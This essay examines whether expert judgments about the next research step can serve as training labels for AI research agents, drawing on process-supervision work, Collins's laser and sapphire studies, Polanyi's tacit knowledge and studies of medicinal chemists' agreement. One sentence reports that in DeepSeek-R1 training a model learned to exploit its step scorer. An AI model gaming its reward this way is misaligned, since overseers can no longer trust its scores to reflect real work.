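# Tacit knowledge and expert disagreement in judging the next research step

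## What it means to label a research step

Research taste is skill at judging which questions and experiments are worth pursuing before anyone knows their results. Students mostly learn it by working beside good researchers, and textbooks contain little of it. It now matters to AI developers because language models can run experiments by themselves, and something has to decide which ones to run. One way to teach a model to make these decisions is to train it on labels, which are recorded verdicts on examples of good and bad choices. This requires experts who can supply the verdicts, and the verdicts have to reflect how good the choices are.

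Suppose a team adds two new components to its usual recipe for training a small language model. It expects a test score of about 72 and gets 68. Three experienced researchers each propose a different next step. The first would repeat the run with a new random seed, the number that sets the model's starting weights and the order of its training data, because the 68 may just be bad luck. The second would remove one of the new components and train again. The third would stop training and read through the data for duplicates and broken files. We will call these the repeat, the removal and the data check.

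Marking one of these steps "correct" could mean that most experts would choose it, that it turned out to find the fault, or that it was the best bet given what the team knew that morning. A step can easily meet one of these standards and fail another. If the cause was a corrupted file, a judge looking back will favour the data check. But if scores on this task routinely swing by four points from one seed to the next, the repeat may well have been the better bet, and the data check found the fault by luck.

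### Choosing a problem and choosing an experiment

In *TasteVal*, a benchmark that compares AI models with human researchers, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) define research taste as the ability to pick interesting problems, design experiments and interpret the results. However, they give every participant a fixed problem and measure only how well the participant experiments on it. The distinction between choosing a problem and experimenting on it also matters for labels. Deciding whether raising this test score is worth a month of work is a different judgment from then deciding what to run tonight. Feedback on tonight's run may arrive tomorrow, while feedback on how the month was spent may take years and depends on what other people do with the result. All three experts in the example have already accepted the problem, so their disagreement doesn't show who would have picked a better one. Their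 proposals are next-step judgments, which are judgments made at a given point in a project about what to do next.

Some researchers use "taste" more broadly. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) defines it as the ability to judge and propose ideas with potential for long-term scientific impact, and uses citations as the label. That definition is of little use to the three experts, because re-runs don't get cited. In *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice*, Trehan and Chopra (2026) object to such measures even for whole papers, arguing that citations reflect the visibility of authors and laboratories more than the quality of the work, and arrive years late. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* partly answers the objection about visibility, because its gains hold when the papers compared are matched on author and institution, but the delay is still a problem.

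Jaffe and Sherburn's transcripts show some of the narrower skill at work. In the strongest human attempts, the researchers began by measuring how much scores varied from run to run, and later discarded any single-run improvement smaller than that. The humans also typically changed one thing per experiment. Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5.1 rarely re-ran an experiment with a different seed, and it bundled several training runs into one experiment. In our example, the strongest humans would have done the repeat at the start of the project, so they would already have known whether four points mattered when the 68 came in. The quality of one step can therefore depend on a step taken much earlier.

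### Why developers want labels on steps

A step-level label is a judgment of one step of a piece of work, such as the data check. An outcome label is based on how the work turned out, such as the final score or whether the method held up. Outcome labels don't depend on anyone's opinion, but they can be scarce. Ought's *The spectrum* (2022), an early argument for supervising how AI systems work and not only what they produce, says that outcome data for long tasks such as alignment research is somewhere between expensive and impossible to collect.

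Machine-learning experiments can be expensive. In TasteVal, an expert's attempt at one task cost $9,123 on average, including salary and computing, with use of a single graphics processor capped at 40 hours. Each attempt produced one official score for a whole sequence of decisions. Labeling a step takes only an expert's time, because no experiment has to be run.

Results also come late, so the score right after a step is a poor guide to the step's value. *Learning What to Investigate Next* (Samanta, Efroni and colleagues, 2026) describes research agents at Meta for which the consequences of a decision may appear only several investigations later. A failed experiment can help later work by ruling out a wrong hypothesis, while one that raises the score immediately can lead to a dead end.

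A label taken from one result is also noisy. Jaffe and Sherburn re-ran 24 experiments nine times each with new random seeds to measure how much scores vary by chance. They estimate that even a forecaster who knew each experiment's true average score would miss the observed score by about a fifth of the usual change between consecutive experiments. This is a lower bound because it leaves out differences between correct implementations of the same description.

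Even a clean, prompt and inexpensive final score would not by itself show where the work failed. For this reason, *Beyond Final Scores* (2026), an evaluation of AI agents on long research tasks, breaks the work into choosing a direction, carrying it out and responding to the result. The team with the 68 might have had a bad idea, or a good idea and a bug. If the bug was at fault, a model trained to avoid the idea would learn the wrong lesson.

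### Where step labels came from

The best-known step labels come from mathematics. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) compares two ways of training a reward model, which learns from labels to score outputs. Outcome supervision gives the model feedback on a solution's final answer, while process supervision gives it feedback on every step. At OpenAI, a version of GPT-4 wrote solutions one step to a line, and human labelers marked each line positive, negative or neutral. In the main phase, the labelers stopped at the first negative step. The filtered training set held about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions.

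The reward model learned to predict the probability that each step was correct. The team multiplied these probabilities to score each solution, then picked the highest-scoring one from many candidates. The picks were right on 78.2% of 500 held-out problems, better than a reward model trained on outcomes and better than a majority vote among the candidates. Because the two reward models had different training sets, the team repeated the comparison with smaller models trained on identical data, using the large reward model instead of humans to label the steps, and step labels again gave better results. Lightman and colleagues attribute the advantage to more precise feedback, since a step label shows where a long solution went wrong, while an outcome label shows only that it did.

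One of their solutions goes from 5x = 2(3x − 7) to 5x = 6x − 14. Anyone who knows some algebra can confirm that step, and its validity does not depend on the next one. But the labels also required a less factual judgment. The instructions defined a positive step as one that was correct and made progress towards the solution, and a neutral step as one that was correct but made no progress. In an early phase, where labelers could steer solutions one step at a time, some solutions got stuck in long strings of reasonable but neutral steps. Choosing among valid steps is much closer to what a researcher does, and checking validity does not help with it. The scoring rule that performed best counted neutral steps as positive, so it did not separate steps that advanced a solution from correct steps that did not.

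Lightman and colleagues left open how far their result applies beyond mathematics. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's report on a reasoning model, lists step-scoring reward models among its unsuccessful attempts. Steps were hard to define in general reasoning and hard to judge, and a model in training learned to exploit the scorer. Developers have since looked for ways to avoid human labelers. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes one method that derives step scores from outcome labels.

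### Why a next experiment is different

The repeat, the removal and the data check are all valid, and none is a mistake in the way that 5x = 6x + 14 would be. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) says that, for AI agents in general, the correctness of a single action is not as clear-cut as it is in mathematics, and developers must estimate it from eventual outcomes. But they can't always infer a step's correctness from the outcome. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) rewards a model for predicting whether a solution will turn out right, and argues that this makes the model better at checking steps. The argument assumes that the validity of the steps determines the outcome, but three valid experiments can have quite different outcomes.

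When the team chooses a check, the best it can do is make a good bet. Suppose the team judges from experience that there is a 50% chance the cause is seed noise, 30% that it is the new component and 20% that it is bad data, and that each check can confirm or rule out its own cause. Repeating the run and removing the component take eight hours each, and reading the data takes two. To find the cause soonest on average, the team should start with the check that has the highest probability of finding it per hour. That is the data check, at 0.20/2 = 0.10, against roughly 0.06 for the repeat and 0.04 for the removal, so the team should check the least likely cause first. If reading the data also took eight hours, the repeat should come first and the data check last. Three experts could therefore agree on every probability and still disagree about which check to run first, because one of them reads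 data faster.

Nobody writes these numbers down, but experienced researchers remember rough versions of them from past projects, and having decent estimates is probably a good part of taste. *rTaste* (2026), another evaluation of AI agents, makes the dependence on prior belief explicit by counting a run as worthwhile only when the result is in real doubt beforehand and the researcher can still forecast it well enough to guide a decision. By that standard, the repeat is sensible if the team has never measured its seed noise and wasteful if it has. A label that says "repeat: good" therefore omits the reason the repeat was good unless it also records what the team knew.

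Samanta and colleagues try to estimate the value of such bets from experience. Before each decision, their system forecasts how much more the best score will rise by the end of the project. Suppose the data check leaves the score at 68 and the repair that follows lifts it to 72, where it stays. The score still had four points to rise before each step, so the check gets credit even though it didn't raise the score itself. A pointless step in the same place would get the same credit. The system therefore compares the actual rise with its forecast, and over many projects pointless steps should earn less credit than useful ones. But the forecast is for the state of the project, assuming the same agent continues, so it does not rank the repeat against the removal.

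### Measuring agreement

Without a fact to check against, developers often fall back on asking whether experts agree. The agreement rate is the share of items on which two raters give the same verdict. Some of that agreement would occur if both tossed coins, and kappa corrects for it:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two raters choose between two experiments and each rater picks each option half the time, they will agree on 50% of items by chance. If they actually agree on 70%, kappa is (0.70 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.40, or two-fifths of the way from chance to perfect agreement. With three equally popular options, as in the example, chance agreement falls to a third, and the same 70% gives a kappa of 0.55. When most verdicts are the same, chance agreement rises and kappa falls. If both raters call 90% of steps "good", they will agree 82% of the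 time by chance, so 85% agreement gives a kappa of only 0.17.

An agreement rate is hard to interpret without knowing how often each verdict occurred and who the raters were. Lightman and colleagues admitted only labelers who matched the researchers' labels at least 75% of the time on a screening test. That figure shows that labelers could learn the researchers' standard, but it doesn't measure how often two labelers working independently would agree.

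Trehan and Chopra supply a figure closer to research taste. They showed people a project's goal, its results so far and two possible next directions, one recommended by the project's authors and one borrowed from a similar paper. Ten people gave 108 responses. They abstained in 13, which the rules allowed when the question seemed underdetermined, and picked the authors' direction in 58 of the other 95, or 61.1%. If chance agreement is taken as 50%, kappa is about 0.22. The sample is so small that the true rate could plausibly lie between 51% and 70%, and kappa between about zero and 0.4, even if the 95 answers were independent, which they were not. Trehan and Chopra decline to treat the authors' choice as objectively correct, so 61.1% is a measure of agreement rather than accuracy. It also concerns the direction of follow-up work, which is a larger choice than the next experiment.

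### Reasons, agreement and results

Three questions about the experts are easily confused: whether they can state their reasons, whether their choices agree, and whether their choices lead to better results. A yes to one does not imply a yes to another.

The expert who advocates the data check might explain clearly why data faults are common and still be wrong nine times out of ten. A colleague might choose well for years and say only that the curve looked funny. That colleague has tacit knowledge, which a person uses but has not stated or cannot state in words. A label can record the colleague's choice even without the reason. Agreement among experts can also mislead. If all three come from one laboratory where everyone re-runs the seed by reflex, their agreement rate would be close to 100%, but their advice would waste a day on a task with almost no seed noise. And if each of the three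 routes finds the fault in about the same time, the experts can disagree completely without delaying the team.

The evidence needed also differs. To test stated reasons, someone has to write them down and see whether a newcomer can work from them. To measure agreement, two raters have to judge the same item without conferring. To get results, someone has to run the experiments, including those the experts would have rejected. That evidence is scarce because a project's records contain the results of the experiment the team ran, but not of the alternatives it passed over.

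## Laser builders and sapphire measurements: skill that was not in the papers

In the early 1970s, several British laboratories tried to build a new kind of laser that a Canadian laboratory had described in print. The sociologist Harry Collins (1974) followed their attempts in *The TEA Set* and found nobody who had succeeded using only written sources. He later studied a Russian measurement that Western laboratories had failed to match for about 20 years. Everyone involved knew what result they wanted, so both studies are about skill at making an experiment work, and only indirectly about skill at choosing one. But the physicists still had to decide what to try next, and how to make those decisions was part of what they learned from each other.

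### Copying a laser

A gas laser needs an even electrical discharge through its gas, but at high pressure the discharge tends to collapse into an arc. A Canadian defence laboratory, which Collins calls Origin, prevented this by using pulses too short for an arc to form. It first ran its transversely excited atmospheric pressure (TEA) laser in early 1968, but military secrecy delayed the announcement until 1970. The equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, and anyone who had already built the simpler version could build another in a few days.

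In 1971 Collins located seven British laboratories that had built the laser or were building it. He interviewed their members, and later people at the five North American laboratories that had helped bring the technique to Britain. He mapped 12 links through which useful information had passed. All involved personal contact, mostly visits and phone calls, and in four cases someone worked temporarily at another laboratory. Every laboratory that taught others had a working laser of its own. Physicists described two attempts to learn from someone who "had all the particulars" but had never built one, and both failed.

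Some of this was deliberate secrecy. One physicist said that he told visitors the truth, but "not the whole truth". But the builders also didn't fully understand what they had built. One had four contradictory theories of how such lasers worked, so he could hardly have told a visitor which details mattered. In a Physics Today *Q&A*, Collins describes one detail that did. People who had visited a working laser copied the metal frame that held a large capacitor close to the top electrode. People working from the circuit diagram, which didn't show how long the wires should be, put the heavy capacitor on the bench. The wire to the electrode was then too long, so its inductance, which resists rapid changes in current, was too high for the laser to work.

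In another case, the instructions were stricter than necessary. A source laboratory supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that they had to be machined very precisely. One British laboratory found this impossibly difficult. Meanwhile, another British laboratory had filed its electrodes roughly to shape and an American one had used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both worked. Collins estimates that a conversation between the British laboratories could have saved perhaps six months and £2,000.

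Collins does not claim that building the laser from print was impossible. Someone could have reinvented it, and a later article included scale drawings and part numbers. An American laboratory had started building from that article when he wrote, although it first phoned the authors to check the tolerances. He also acknowledges that the case suits his argument unusually well. The field was new, so the physicists had learned little of the skill as students, and the work was experimental, so much of the skill was visible in the apparatus.

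### Repeating a measurement from Moscow

The second study, *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001), shows more of the decisions made between runs. It describes attempts to measure the quality factor, or Q, of sapphire crystals. Q measures how slowly an object stops ringing after someone strikes it. Physicists who build gravitational-wave detectors want mirrors with a very high Q because these add less noise to the signal. Vladimir Braginsky's team at Moscow State University had long reported values of up to 4 × 10⁸ for sapphire at room temperature. Groups at Caltech, Stanford, Perth and Glasgow tried to repeat the result, but until the summer of 1999 nobody outside Moscow had measured more than about 5 × 10⁷, an eighth of the Russian figure.

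To make the measurement, a physicist hangs a sapphire cylinder in a loop of thread inside a vacuum chamber, sets it vibrating, and uses a laser to track how the vibration dies away. Energy that leaks into the thread, the clamp or the remaining air makes the Q look lower than it is, and very little can make it look higher. A low Q could therefore mean that the crystal was poor or that the physicist had hung it badly.

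In the summer of 1998, members of the Glasgow group spent a week in Moscow. Shortly afterwards a Moscow physicist, whom Collins calls Checkhov, spent a week in Glasgow. Neither visit produced a high Q. Checkhov left a crystal behind, and the Glasgow group worked on it for three weeks with 20 different suspensions, but the highest Q they reached was about 2 × 10⁷. When they told him, he looked through the Moscow notebooks and replied that this crystal wasn't as good as he had said. The group continued to trust him, and he returned in 1999 with another piece of sapphire. After a further week of work they measured a Q above 10⁸, the first in the West. One member of the group later repeated the measurement at Stanford with no Russian present.

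Much of what passed between the groups was technique. Checkhov hung the crystal on a very short thread of fine Chinese silk, whereas the Glasgow group had used steel piano wire. He greased the thread in one of two ways. He either hung the crystal first on a thicker thread coated in lard, which left a thin ring of grease for the fine thread to sit in, or ran the fine thread across the bridge of his nose or behind his ear. The Glasgow group adopted the ear method and found that the results depended on whose ear they used, so they distinguished "Fred-grease" from "George-grease" in their notebooks. Braginsky's team had already mentioned the fatty film in a book, but nobody could put the right amount into words.

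Other lessons concerned what to run next and when to stop. The leader of the Glasgow group, whom Collins calls Donald, said that they mostly learned patience. When several runs in a morning gave the same Q, they had been tempted to accept it. Checkhov would carry on for days, changing the set-up by tiny amounts. He also halved the time spent pumping air out of the chamber before each measurement, which had been about two and a half hours, because a rougher vacuum was good enough for exploring. He kept the best vacuum for the final measurement. Someone could have recorded each of these next-step judgments as a choice between two options: whether to accept a reading or adjust the clamp and run again, and whether to pump for another hour or run now.

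Donald trusted Checkhov partly because of his predictions. When Checkhov suggested a change, the reading would improve, and when he warned that a change would make it worse, it did. This is research taste on a very small scale, because he judged each change before anyone had tried it. But the evidence is Donald's recollection, and Collins does not report how many predictions failed.

How long a group should keep trying also depends on how hard the experiment is, which the published papers did not report. Suppose a group thinks the Moscow result has a 50% chance of being real. If it expects a competent team to succeed on half its attempts, five failures should lower that chance to about 3%. If it expects success only once in 20 attempts, five failures leave the chance at 44%, and 20 failures leave it at 26%. Trying again is a poor next step in the first case and may be a sensible one in the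 second. The cases differ only in the expected success rate, which Checkhov could have estimated and written down. Collins recommends that papers report roughly how many runs the first success took and how many a new one takes now.

### Five reasons a newcomer might miss something

For the sapphire study, Collins narrows tacit knowledge to what scientists can pass on by personal contact, and lists five kinds.

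| Kind | Why the newcomer doesn't have it | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Concealed | The expert hides it, or journals have no room for it | Laser builders showed visitors only part of the apparatus |
| Mismatched salience | The expert doesn't realize the newcomer needs it, and the newcomer doesn't know to ask | Checkhov's very short threads |
| Ostensive | Words don't convey it, but pointing or demonstrating does | How much grease is enough |
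| Unrecognized | Neither of them knows that it matters, but the newcomer copies it anyway | The frame that held the laser's capacitor |
| Uncognized | People do it without knowing how, like forming sentences in their own language | Apparently none between Moscow and Glasgow |

Only the last kind makes expertise sound impossible to write down, and Collins thinks it played no part in the sapphire transfer, because both groups already shared the broad language of science. Someone could have mentioned, demonstrated or eventually worked out most of the knowledge the Glasgow group lacked. The studies are therefore strong evidence that papers omit important skills, but much weaker evidence that nobody could state them.

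### Knowing more than we can tell

Collins recalls in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, a reply to reviewers, that he learned from a referee of the laser paper that he was writing about tacit knowledge. The idea came from Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist who turned to philosophy. His best-known statement of it, in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), is that "we can know more than we can tell". Chuma, Otsuka and colleagues (2026) retell his main examples in *Where Polanyi Meets Galois*. We can recognize a familiar face among a thousand but usually cannot say how. A witness who can't describe a face can still build a likeness with a police Identikit, by choosing a nose, a mouth and a hairline from a stock of drawings. In *Personal Knowledge* (1958), a pianist falters when he turns his attention to his fingers. Polanyi also argued there that an art nobody can specify in detail has to pass from master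 to apprentice by example.

Polanyi also applied the idea to research problems. He argued that to see a good problem, a scientist must already have some tacit sense of what would solve it. Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, replied that nothing tacit is necessary. He said a searcher needs a way to generate candidate solutions and a test that recognizes a correct one, and can guide the search with rules of thumb that people can state. Chuma and colleagues, who are promoting a computer memory of their own design, judge that later systems support only half of this reply. In AlphaGo, which plays Go, and AlphaProof, which proves theorems, a trained network proposes moves or proof steps and an exact test checks the outcome. Generating and testing works, but nobody can state how the network ranks its options. A team choosing its next experiment usually lacks such a reliable test.

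The philosopher Gilbert Ryle gave a more general reason why rules are not enough. If acting intelligently always meant consulting a rule first, then choosing and applying that rule, which can also be done well or badly, would require a second rule. The second would require a third, and nobody could ever start. At some point a person has to apply a rule well without consulting another. Collins (2010), in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, credits a similar regress to Ludwig Wittgenstein and illustrates it with the rule "do not walk too close to others in the street". Following it requires knowing what "too close" means on an empty pavement and in a crowd.

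A research team could adopt the rule "repeat the run if the drop in score is small". Someone would then have to decide what counts as small for this test and this model. The team could write that down too, and probably should, but the new rule would also need interpreting. This regress shows that the team can't replace all of its judgment with statements, but it doesn't identify any particular fact that the team can't state.

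Instructions to labelers have the same problem, because no definition of "progress" could have covered every step that Lightman and colleagues asked them to judge. Lightman and colleagues screened labelers by comparing verdicts on examples, which is closer to Polanyi's apprenticeship than to a written rule.

### Whether a choice can carry the knowledge

In his 2010 book, Collins replaced the five kinds with three, sorted by what stops people from stating the knowledge. Relational tacit knowledge goes unstated only because someone is keeping a secret or doesn't know what the other person needs to hear. Somatic tacit knowledge depends on the human body and brain, as in riding a bicycle. Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a society, and people acquire it by living in that society. In his reply to reviewers, Collins says that his earlier writings had confused the three, that they usually occur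 together, and that a lot of what the laser builders knew was relational.

A choice between two experiments can reveal relational knowledge. If Checkhov repeatedly chose "run now" over "pump for another hour", a record of his choices would show the habit even if he never thought to mention it. But it would take many choices to learn what he could say in one sentence, so this method makes more sense for habits the expert hasn't noticed. It also won't help if the expert is hiding something, because a physicist who withholds a trick in conversation can withhold it when labeling. Even a sincere-sounding "I can't explain it" deserves some caution. Lynch (2013), in *At the margins of tacit knowledge*, observes that people have used the unclear boundary between tacit and explicit knowledge strategically in labor conflicts and to protect professional autonomy.

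A choice can convey an experimenter's judgment but not the somatic knowledge, or bodily skill, needed to act on it. Nobody learns to polish tungsten wire from seeing that an expert prefers it to silk. The preference may even mislead a beginner, because tungsten gives a higher Q only to people who can polish and clamp it. Recognition is easier to capture. In one run that Collins watched, a Glasgow physicist looked at the ring of grease on the crystal and judged that there wasn't quite enough. His verdicts could become labels if each were paired with a photograph of the ring.

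Collins gives another example that resembles labeling. An old warehouseman cannot list where everything is, but he goes to the right shelf when someone shows him a broken part. If someone asked him about every part in turn, his answers would add up to a complete catalog that he could never have written himself. This works because the warehouse holds a fixed stock, whereas research projects keep producing situations that nobody has asked the expert about.

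Collective knowledge is the hardest case. Collins points out that a machine can do much of a master baker's work, but judging whether the finished loaf is acceptable depends on the standards of the people who eat bread. Research is similar, since whether a four-point gain is worth a month of work depends partly on what other researchers currently find surprising. An expert's choice can record the community's verdict on one case at one date, but it doesn't convey the ability to notice when the standard has changed. Taber (2013), reviewing the book, reports Collins's view that individuals are parasites feeding on knowledge located in society, which implies that someone who leaves the community will gradually lose touch. A developer could keep buying new labels from current researchers, but the model would then be relying on other people's membership in the community. Collins says only that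 nobody can foresee how to make collective knowledge explicit, and he allows that some future discovery might do it.

The boundaries between the kinds of tacit knowledge are disputable. Taber treats the craft knowledge that laboratories pass on by exchanging staff as collective, while Collins calls much of the laser builders' knowledge relational. Collins's classification seems better for the details he reports, since a single phone call could have conveyed "keep the wire short" or "banister rail will do".

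### From "cannot be stated" to "cannot be labeled"

Experts can label cases even when they can't state the judgment behind their labels. In Polanyi's Identikit example, a witness who can't describe a nose can still pick one drawing over another, and a preference pair requires only that kind of choice. Stating a judgment means giving a rule or reason that someone else can apply, while showing it means giving verdicts on cases and leaving the learner to work out what the cases have in common.

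Thomas Kuhn, the historian of science, argued in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) that students acquire much of their competence from exemplars, which are standard problems together with their accepted solutions. A physics student may understand a chapter and still be unable to do the exercises at the end. She improves by learning to see a new problem as similar to one she has already solved, without being given a rule for judging similarity. The reward model trained on Lightman and colleagues' mathematics labels learned in a comparable way. It learned to find errors even though the negative labels didn't explain them.

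Collins could reply that such cases don't involve tacit knowledge. In his 2010 book, he holds that anything an intermediary can pass on is explicit, and a file of labels is an intermediary. If a model learned from the file to choose experiments well, then the knowledge was never tacit in his sense. This reply is only about what counts as tacit, so it leaves open how much of an expert's judgment a file of labels can pass on.

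A label can leave out the situation the expert was responding to. Suppose someone in 1971 had collected hundreds of circuit diagrams and labeled each one by whether the laser worked. Identical diagrams would have carried opposite labels. Collecting more would not have helped unless someone also recorded the length of the wire, which a person reading the diagram had no reason to think mattered.

Machine-learning experiments are easier to record, because one team can copy another's code exactly. For the run that scored 68 instead of 72, the log would probably contain the code, the settings and the scores during training. But the expert who recommended checking the data may have found corrupted files from the same source a month earlier and never mentioned it. Without that fact, a model trained on her label learns to check the data whenever a score is four points low. Kuhn's student has an advantage,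 because a textbook problem includes everything needed to solve it.

A labeler's verdict also depends on the options she is given, just as a witness can only choose a nose that is in the kit. If she sees only the repeat and the removal, her verdict can't show that she would have thought of the data check at once. Labels on pairs therefore test how well a person chooses between proposals, but not how well she comes up with them.

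Developers also have to decide whose labels to collect. In the laser study that would have been simple, because a working laser shows that its builder has the skill. It is much harder when the right result is in dispute. Collins calls this the experimenters' regress. Scientists need to know the right result to tell which experiments were competent, but they need competent experiments to find the right result. Pinch (2013) sees a tension between this argument and Collins's treatment of tacit knowledge as something real that people either have or lack. Next-step judgment usually falls between the laser case and the disputed one. Researchers can establish whether a bug exists, but finding it doesn't prove that checking for it was the best next step.

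### Similar performance without shared knowledge

In *The Social Theory of Practices* (1994), Stephen Turner, a philosopher of social science, rejects a common assumption in accounts of tacit knowledge, that people who perform alike have acquired the same hidden thing. He argues that nobody can copy a habit directly from one person to another. Each person builds up habits from experience and corrects them when something goes wrong, and different habits can produce the same behavior. *Taking the Collective Out of Tacit Knowledge* (2013), Turner's reply to Collins, argues that such accounts confuse claims about what is logically necessary with factual claims about groups. His *Introduction* (2014) to a later book adds that one performer's ability to replace another doesn't show whether the same causes are at work in both.

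Collins's own cases contain some support for this. Filed electrodes and banister rail both made working lasers. In July 1999, weeks after the Glasgow success, an Australian group briefly reported that it had independently replicated the Russian sapphire results using a tungsten wire. These cases show that a successful result is poor evidence that two groups share a method, although the differences are in equipment and don't reveal what was in anyone's head. Collins can still answer that the Glasgow group succeeded with Moscow's method only after working alongside someone from Moscow. Turner can accept this, since watching Checkhov and getting his corrections would also help each member of the group form their own habits.

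Suppose one expert repeats a run whenever the drop in score is under five points, and another repeats it whenever the team has tried only one seed. Neither has ever put the habit into words. Both would repeat the run that scored 68, because the drop was four points and the team had used one seed. They disagree whenever one condition holds without the other. If a four-point drop has already held up over five seeds, the first expert still repeats the run and the second moves on. After a ten-point drop on a single seed, only the second repeats it. If the two habits lead to different decisions on one project in 20, the experts agree 95% of the time, which looks like shared knowledge even though they disagree on every project that separates the habits.

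If Turner is right, we should expect experts to disagree even when all of them are competent. Disagreement should be rare on routine steps, where everyone has been corrected by similar feedback, and more common on unfamiliar ones. Kuhn also expected competent scientists to disagree when they choose between theories. But on Collins's account, a rater who departs from the community's standards may not have spent enough time in the community. The modest agreement that Trehan and Chopra found on research directions fits Turner's view, but it could also mean that the raters had too little information about the project.

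Asking the experts to explain their judgments may not settle the matter. In *Making the Tacit Explicit* (2012), Turner suggests that people make tacit knowledge explicit by constructing an explanation "on the fly" to fill a gap in a particular audience's understanding. An expert might then give a student one reason for the data check and a colleague another, without lying to either. A reason recorded beside a label would be a second piece of evidence about the judgment, and researchers can compare it with the expert's actual choices, as they have done with medicinal chemists.

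## Medicinal chemists choosing which compounds to pursue

A drug project often begins with a test of many compounds against a protein involved in a disease. The test can produce hundreds of hits, which is more than a team can follow up, so medicinal chemists look through the structures and pick the most promising. Following up a compound means making and testing variants of it, so the chemists have to guess whether the variants will be easy to make and safe, and whether any will bind the protein more strongly.

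Chemists choose which compounds to pursue throughout a project, and these choices are unusually easy to study. A structure fits in a small drawing, so researchers can show the same one to 20 chemists and show it to one of them again a month later. Nobody could have done that with the Glasgow physicists' decisions about when to stop pumping. But the three main studies showed chemists structures with almost no information about a project, so they measured a general sense of which compounds are promising, which is only part of judging the next step.

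### Agreement with colleagues and with oneself

In 2002 the drug company Pharmacia had 13 medicinal chemists review about 22,000 compounds it might buy and reject any they thought undesirable. *Assessment of the Consistency of Medicinal Chemists in Reviewing Sets of Compounds* (Lajiness, Maggiora and Shanmugasundaram, 2004) describes an experiment built into this review. The researchers divided the compounds into 11 lists of about 2,000 and secretly added the same 250 compounds to each. A very experienced senior chemist had already rejected all 250. Most of the 13 chemists reviewed two lists, so they saw these 250 compounds twice.

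The chemists rejected quite different compounds. According to Ertl and Schuffenhauer's *Estimation of synthetic accessibility score of drug-like molecules based on molecular complexity* (2009), a second chemist rejected only 24% of the compounds that a first rejected. Derek Lowe, a medicinal chemist and columnist, puts this overlap at 23%, and at 28% for the 250 planted compounds. He also reports that when chemists saw the planted compounds again, they repeated their own earlier rejections 50% of the time.

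The 24% may be close to chance, because if each chemist rejected a random fifth of the list, 20% of one chemist's rejections would match another's. The gap between 28% and 50% is more informative because both figures concern the same 250 compounds. Lowe (2015) describes an unnamed study, apparently the Pharmacia experiment, in which chemists differed from themselves about as much as from each other. If he does mean that experiment, his own figures contradict this description.

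Kutchukian, Vasilyeva and colleagues (2012), in *Inside the Mind of a Medicinal Chemist*, found a similar gap at Novartis. Over two months, 19 chemists reviewed about 4,000 fragments, small molecules that chemists build up into drugs, and marked the ones they would follow up if the fragments were hits. The team sent out 227 of the fragments more than once to measure consistency. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, the chemists averaged 0.52 against their own earlier choices and 0.28 against their colleagues'. Two people who each accepted half the fragments at random would score about 0.33, so 0.28 is very little agreement.

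The chemists disagreed partly about how many fragments to accept. Individual chemists accepted from 7% to 97% of them. Those who said they picked only the best accepted 13% on average, and those who said they excluded only the worst accepted 61%. If two chemists ranked every fragment in the same order, but one accepted the top 13% and the other the top 61%, they would still disagree on 48% of the fragments.

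At least three-quarters of the chemists agreed on only 8% of the fragments, rejecting 7% and accepting 1%. Kutchukian and colleagues conclude that chemists agree mainly about what is bad. They argue that a general habit of rejecting can't explain the difference, since the chemists accepted 45% of fragments on average. But when agreement requires three-quarters of the chemists, even a slight tendency to reject produces a large imbalance. If 19 chemists each accepted 45% of fragments at random, at least 15 of them would agree to reject about 3% of fragments and to accept only about 0.3%. The chemists agreed more often than that, but some of the imbalance would have appeared even if they had no shared idea of a bad fragment.

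Asking chemists to choose between two compounds avoids the problem of cut-offs, because strict and lenient chemists both have to pick one. In *Extracting medicinal chemistry intuition via preference machine learning*, Choung, Vianello and colleagues (2023), also at Novartis, asked chemists to imagine an early stage of a project and say which of two compounds they would follow up. The team deliberately kept the question vague to get quick answers based on gut feeling.

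Before the main study, 9 chemists completed one trial round and 14 completed another. Each round had 200 different pairs and 20 repeats. Kappa between chemists was 0.40 in the first round and 0.32 in the second, while kappa for chemists' agreement with their own earlier answers averaged about 0.6 in both. If chance agreement is 50%, chemists agreed with each other on 66% to 70% of pairs and with themselves on about 80%. Individual chemists' kappas for self-agreement ranged from 0.16 to 1, but 20 repeats are too few to tell who was actually more consistent.

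After the first round, some chemists complained about "plague vs. cholera" pairs, in which both compounds contained groups known to be toxic. The team filtered out compounds with such problems, but agreement was lower in the next round. The drop may not reflect a real change, because the rounds involved different numbers of chemists. But the filter could also have lowered agreement, because it would have removed easy pairs, in which only one compound had an obvious problem.

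### More than carelessness

If all chemists had the same preferences but each marked the wrong compound at random 10% of the time, two colleagues would agree on 82% of pairs, because both would be right on 81% and both wrong on 1%. A chemist who judged the same pairs twice would also agree with herself on 82%. Random slips alone would therefore make chemists agree with themselves as often as with colleagues. In all three studies they agreed with themselves more often, so chemists must also differ from one another in some lasting way.

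Memory is an alternative explanation for the gap. In the 2023 trial rounds, a chemist might have recognized a repeated pair and given the same answer to be consistent. The gap also appeared in the 2012 study, where this is less likely because the repeats were in separate batches of about 500 fragments.

The trial rounds also suggest how much of the disagreement comes from chemists' own inconsistency. Colleagues disagreed on 30% to 34% of pairs, and chemists disagreed with themselves on about 20%. Even with identical preferences, chemists this inconsistent would have disagreed with each other on about 20% of pairs. Lasting differences in preference therefore account for only about 10 to 14 percentage points, or between a third and two-fifths of the total. Even a careful chemist might waver between two compounds that seem equally good, so the inconsistency isn't necessarily carelessness.

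The lasting differences probably come partly from experience. Lowe says that chemists have "all been burned by different compound classes", so they avoid different structures. The Novartis chemists had worked on different kinds of drug target. Kutchukian and colleagues add that many compounds can lead to a successful drug, so a chemist may reasonably choose one that suits her skills, as a chess player chooses an opening. The same fragment can be a good next step for a chemist who knows how to modify its ring system and a poor one for a chemist who doesn't.

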